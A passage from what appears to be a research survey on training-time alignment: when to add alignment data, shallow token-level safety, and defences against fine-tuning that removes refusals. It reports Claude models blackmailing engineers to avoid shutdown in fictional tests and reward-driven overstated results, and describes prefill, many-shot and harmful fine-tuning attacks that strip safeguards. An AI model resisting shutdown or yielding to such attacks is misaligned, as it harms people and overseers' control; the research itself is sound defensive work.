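| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9%, then 9% | 51%, then 21% |
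| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6%, then 14% | 67%, then 42% |
| A short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1%, then 9% | 74%, then 43% |

The documents affected the base model more when they came later in training, even though models given them late were trained on only a tenth as many. After post-training, a short late stage of aligned documents worked as well as including them throughout training. Misaligned documents added late left the model worse than the ordinary one, but training on ten times as many throughout left it better. If the documents were only evidence about how an AI behaves, more of them should have done more damage.

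These results suggest that developers can wait until midtraining, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reaches a different conclusion from a better-matched comparison. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, written according to a set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model saw the reflections throughout, while another learned to predict the same reflections only during midtraining. The early version followed the written values more closely and chose fewer misaligned actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Late exposure hardly improved either result, but it made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

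On the moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points in one with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. This is close to the scaling claim, since values added late seem to take hold less well as pretraining grows. But the researchers increased model size and training text together, and they measured how hard it is to add values late, not how easily later training removes values learned early. The advantage also depended on post-training that matched the persona from pretraining.

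Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce safety data during pretraining depends on how people use the model. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the danger, turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals, and in some versions tagged harmful passages with a special marker. The model read only safe text until these changes began, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models both before and after post-training. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20% was best.

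Starting at 0% worked best with a safety-aware search, which keeps several possible continuations and discards those the model predicts will be followed by the marker for harmful text. A model that has seen the markers from the beginning presumably predicts them more accurately. Later starts also meant fewer rewritten documents, so timing and quantity changed together. But safety didn't rise steadily with the number of these documents, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

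### What early exposure protects

None of these comparisons fully separates how well a model learns something from how well it keeps it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues measured the two separately in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). In their main experiments, they pretrained models with 135 million weights on web text, then trained them on one subject, such as music, and finally on another, such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the data on the first subject into pretraining.

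The researchers then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. Early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music at that point, but models with early exposure had forgotten less after the chemistry training. The researchers also fixed the total amount of music data, so any text used in pretraining was unavailable for post-training. Moving data earlier made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. Early exposure had a similar benefit in models with 1 billion weights, though none of the experiments used safety data.

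They explain this with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used, which learns strong features first. Suppose it learns only features with a strength above 0.5, and a feature useful only for music has a strength of 20. If 5% of the pretraining data are music, the feature's effective strength is 1, so the network learns it. Without music data, its effective strength is zero. Post-training can't create an absent feature in this network, so it has to alter features that are also used for other subjects. Later chemistry training overwrites those shared features, but it doesn't change a music-only feature because chemistry data never activate it.

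If safety training works the same way, it may be fragile because post-training stores refusals in features that almost any later training changes. The weight of pretraining evidence may have little to do with this fragility.

### The same data in a different order

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether the order of pretraining data matters. They trained small networks on invented biographies governed by rules, such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". In one group, 40% of the biographies broke a rule throughout pretraining. In the other, that share rose from 5% to 80%, but the total amount of rule-breaking was the same. They then fine-tuned both groups identically on biographies that followed the rules.

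When the networks generated text freely, both groups almost always followed the rules. But when a prompt called for a particular rule, the networks trained on the steady mixture assigned a higher probability to breaking it. The other group was trained mostly on rule-breaking data just before fine-tuning, so it should have done worse if the most recent data always had the most influence. Its early training on mostly correct biographies had produced a more localised mechanism for applying the rules, concentrated in the first layer.

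In another experiment, networks learned two copying tasks and then learned to refuse one of them. Networks that had first practised mainly one task and gradually added the other learned to refuse the right one. Networks that had practised both equally from the start also refused many examples of the task they were supposed to keep. These networks used the same part for both tasks, so changing how they handled one affected the other. Bruijns and colleagues don't know whether large models behave this way.

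An exact Bayesian would reach the same posterior regardless of the order of the biographies, so these results contradict exact updating. They also remove the simplest argument for putting alignment data into the prior, which is that the prior counts for more. Under Bayes' rule, a document counts equally in pretraining and post-training.

The argument for starting alignment during pretraining is that early data help determine which features and circuits form, and later training builds on them. This can make a behaviour learned early last longer, even when the most recent data have more influence on what the model does now. A test given immediately after post-training may miss this benefit. For example, Feng and colleagues' music models performed almost equally well until they were trained on chemistry.

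## Can post-training be made to last without changing pretraining?

Many developers build on a base model that someone else trained, and even a company that trains its own can't repeat pretraining every time it finds a flaw. They have to make alignment last with what they do afterwards. On the log-odds scale, the margin in favour of the aligned character at the end of all training is

L = L₀ + m w − r v

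L₀ is the margin that pretraining leaves, m is the number of alignment examples, and w is the amount each one adds to the margin. Later training includes r examples that weaken alignment, each subtracting v. If L₀ is fixed, a developer can use more alignment examples, make each one more informative, reduce the damage from each later example, or limit the number of those later examples used in training.

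The right remedy depends on who does the later training. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions wants it to keep its refusals, and will cooperate with measures that protect them. Someone who wants the refusals gone will pick the examples that weaken them most and use as many as it takes. A remedy that works for the company may not slow that person down at all.

### Giving reasons as well as examples

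Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chats, whereas in these scenarios the model acts on its own and uses tools. They think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on its "pretraining prior", which includes a lot of science fiction about AI turning on people. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. This fits their explanation, because safety training had supplied more evidence about Claude than about AI systems in general.

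They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The last column gives these rates as log-odds.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% | 0 |
| Cases like the test, with the right choice | 30 million | 15% | +0.5 |
| Cases like the test, with the right choice and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% | +2.2 |
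| The same, but more | 85 million | 1% | +3.3 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% | +3.3 |

Training on ten thousand demonstrations of the right choice, in situations very close to the test, hardly helped. Adding the reasons for the choice made similar data more than four times as effective on the log-odds scale.

A Bayesian would expect demonstrations that include ethical reasoning to work better than bare ones. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the assistant: it has good values, or it merely resists this particular temptation. Under either hypothesis it would refuse to blackmail someone, so a bare demonstration doesn't change the odds between them. If an assistant with good values explains its choice in ethical terms 60% of the time and the other does so 6% of the time, each explanation adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log odds in favor of good values. In the most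 effective dataset per token, the assistant gives thoughtful answers to users who ask for advice about a dilemma, rather than facing one itself.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In a final step, Claude had rewritten each advice answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on aligned answers reduced misalignment further when the prompts included an instruction to be ruthless. Behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

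They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, much like the midtraining in the previous section. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. They guess that a chat in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact can teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

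The gains persisted through reinforcement learning, and models that were better aligned at the start remained better aligned. But Kutasov and colleagues chose training environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

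### How far do the gains spread?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was less optimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* itself provides some support for this. Training on cases like the test lowered the test score without improving the model on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

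In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better generalisation. They had AI agents design post-training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten failures already had good public tests, and Lindsey's concern is largely with behaviour that nobody thought to test.

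Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* instead attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where work that looks successful earns the reward. It argues that character training probably doesn't overcome this. In the formula above, every such reward would add to the r v term for as long as training lasted. Both explanations could be right about different behaviour. A gap in safety training could plausibly explain blackmail in a fictional office, and a bad reward could explain overstated results on a real task.

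More informative data can also change what a model learns from the rest of its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

### Beyond the first few words

The formula treats alignment as a single margin, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and training may change some positions much more than others. The probability of a harmful answer is

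P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest | harmful opening)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probability of its opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that safety training at the time mostly worked this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and it differed from its base model mostly in the first few tokens. When the researchers made the base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training, because pretraining had already taught it how a refusal continues.

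The weakness appears when an attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The aligned model completed a harmful answer 42% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57% of the time when given the first forty.

The ideal posterior would behave differently. Suppose KL-regularised reinforcement learning uses β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for an answer that ends in refusal, and the starting model, once it has begun a harmful answer, breaks off and refuses only 0.1% of the time. The formula for the optimal model also applies to the rest of the answer, so that model would break off 96% of the time. But if the trained model begins a harmful answer only once in a million tries, never learning to break off lowers its score by less than a millionth, and training has almost no examples with which to correct the error. SFT data lacks these examples too, as Qi and colleagues point out, because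 human writers don't naturally start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse.

Researchers took 256 harmful requests, began each answer with up to 100 tokens of harmful text, and trained the model to switch to a refusal. Attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer then succeeded less than 5% of the time. Attacks using an optimised string of characters still succeeded in 18% to 19% of cases on two sets of requests, down from 37% and 66%. The model also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove it.

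Later work looks for the cause in the training process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients under any alignment method, partly because they influence all later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that SFT and DPO mainly change the model's predictions for early tokens and leave its predictions for later ones close to the base model's.

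Other researchers have extended the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and compared them with ordinary DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models became harder to attack by supplying the start of their response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of a harmful answer. A simple classifier could then detect the harmful content from the model's internal activity, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. So the model still represents the answer as harmful after a harmful opening, even if it continues writing.

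*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety alignment of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before replying, which spreads the change from training over the whole assessment. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so control had moved to a later point in the text, but training had also made the reply itself more resistant.

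### Protecting alignment during ordinary fine-tuning

If alignment depends heavily on a few tokens, later training can undo it by changing those tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the opening tokens changed most.

Their remedy reduces v, the damage each later example can do. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

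2σ( β [ln π_aligned − ln π] )

where π is the token's present probability, π_aligned is its probability under the aligned model, and σ is the logistic function. The factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as training makes the token more probable. Suppose a token has become 7.4 times as probable as it was, or 2 nats. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, only 3.6% of the gradient is left. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth, 90% is left. This is close to a KL penalty with a separate strength at every position, so it makes the aligned model a strong prior where the researchers think it matters most.

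After training on the same 100 harmful examples, the constrained model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for an unconstrained one. Training on summaries of harmless conversations raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the constrained model's summaries were almost as good as the unconstrained model's. The constraint reduced performance more on maths problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

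Bach and colleagues remove training examples instead of changing the loss. They found that the examples with the largest gradients damage safety most. In each batch, they therefore discard examples with unusually high or low loss and keep the 20% of the batch closest to the median gradient. They fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded over the course of this training.

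| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate weight directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

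The KL penalty and elastic weight consolidation are the two methods that most resemble a Bayesian prior, and neither was reliable. One possible reason is that a KL penalty protects behaviour only on the prompts used to calculate it, and a model's responses to harmless prompts don't show whether it would still refuse a dangerous one. The Llama results varied so much from stage to stage that the exact figures mean little, but the selection method also did best on a broader set of attacks, at 5.0% compared with 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

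Selection resembles discarding outliers, because the rejected examples are the ones most surprising to the model. Their answers average only 11.5 tokens, and most are surprising because they are short. A company that wants a model to reply with one-word labels needs the kind of example this method discards. Average performance on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning or better, but the method takes 51% more computation.

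Replay, the oldest remedy for forgetting, mixes earlier training data into the new data. This adds a term for old data to the fine-tuning loss, which ordinarily has none. A small amount of replay may be enough. Guo and colleagues damaged models by training them on a hundred harmless examples, then repaired them with ten safety examples, although they added these afterwards instead of mixing them in. Bach and colleagues cite work by Peng and colleagues, who found that random changes to an aligned model's weights leave its safety intact up to a point and then destroy it abruptly. Training on harmful data took models past that point, but mixing in safe examples could keep them from reaching it.

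A company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't have the original safety data. It could instead have the aligned model respond to a set of dangerous requests, then add those refusals to the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues used a similar method to preserve usefulness rather than safety. While teaching their model to recover after starting a harmful answer, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless questions, and it stayed nearly as useful as before.

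### Resisting deliberate removal

All these protections work only if whoever runs the training cooperates. An attacker with a copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss, keep the damaging examples and leave out the refusals.

Some researchers have therefore tried to build resistance into the weights themselves. Bach and colleagues list several approaches, including turning the model's internal representations of harmful content into noise and simulating attacks during training. To simulate attacks, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, sees how far the safeguards fail, adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective, and repeats this many times. Such training aims to reduce v by changing how the network responds to new examples, not by adding evidence for the aligned character, so it relies on the ways gradient training differs from Bayesian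 updating.

Developers have reported that these safeguards withstand hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. But several failed when other researchers made modest changes to the attack, such as using a different learning rate, fine-tuning method or even random seed. Training a model against one set of simulated attacks doesn't necessarily make it resist others. The safeguards may still make attacks harder and more expensive, which offers some protection against people with little skill or money.

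### Why enough contrary evidence wins

Enough contrary evidence will reverse a Bayesian learner's odds, however high they start. Suppose alignment training has left odds of 485 million to 1 in favour of the careful character, or +20 in log-odds. If each example of compliance with a dangerous request subtracts 1.9, as in the first section, eleven examples reverse the odds. Squaring the starting odds only raises that number to 22. To withstand 10,000 examples, the model would need starting odds of about 10⁸²⁵² to 1. An attacker would need more examples than these figures suggest, because the examples are rarely independent, but the attacker can always write more varied ones.

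Only a model that gave a reckless character a prior probability of exactly zero could resist any amount of further training toward it, and it would model language poorly. A developer might not want that prior anyway, because if alignment training had instilled the wrong values, further training couldn't correct them either.

Recognizing the examples as forgeries wouldn't protect a model the way dismissing implausible documents might protect a reader. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the assistant's next words, and those predictions become the assistant's replies. If the model attributed the examples to an attacker and therefore predicted more like them, it would comply with dangerous requests just as readily as if it had taken them as genuine.

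### Restricting access

That leaves the number of contrary examples, r, which a developer can limit by controlling who can train the model. Keeping the weights private prevents people from training the model on enough contrary examples to undo its alignment, but it doesn't make the alignment any deeper.

A company can keep the weights private and still offer fine-tuning as a service. It can then inspect customers' data, add safety examples, limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, and test the result before releasing it. Qi and colleagues suggest that providers consider constraints like the one on the first tokens. Harmless examples can weaken refusals too, so testing the finished model matters more than inspecting the data.

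Restricting training also doesn't restrict prompts. Arora and colleagues found that enough examples of unsafe behaviour in a prompt brought that behaviour back in a post-trained Llama model, with no change to its weights. A company that serves its own model can limit or monitor such prompts, but it has to do this in addition to restricting training.

None of this is possible once the weights are public, and a developer can't recall them. Dombrowski and colleagues needed relatively little computation to remove the safeguards from open models of every size they tried. For open models, the more promising protection is to limit what an attacker gains, for instance by filtering dangerous technical knowledge out of the pretraining data.
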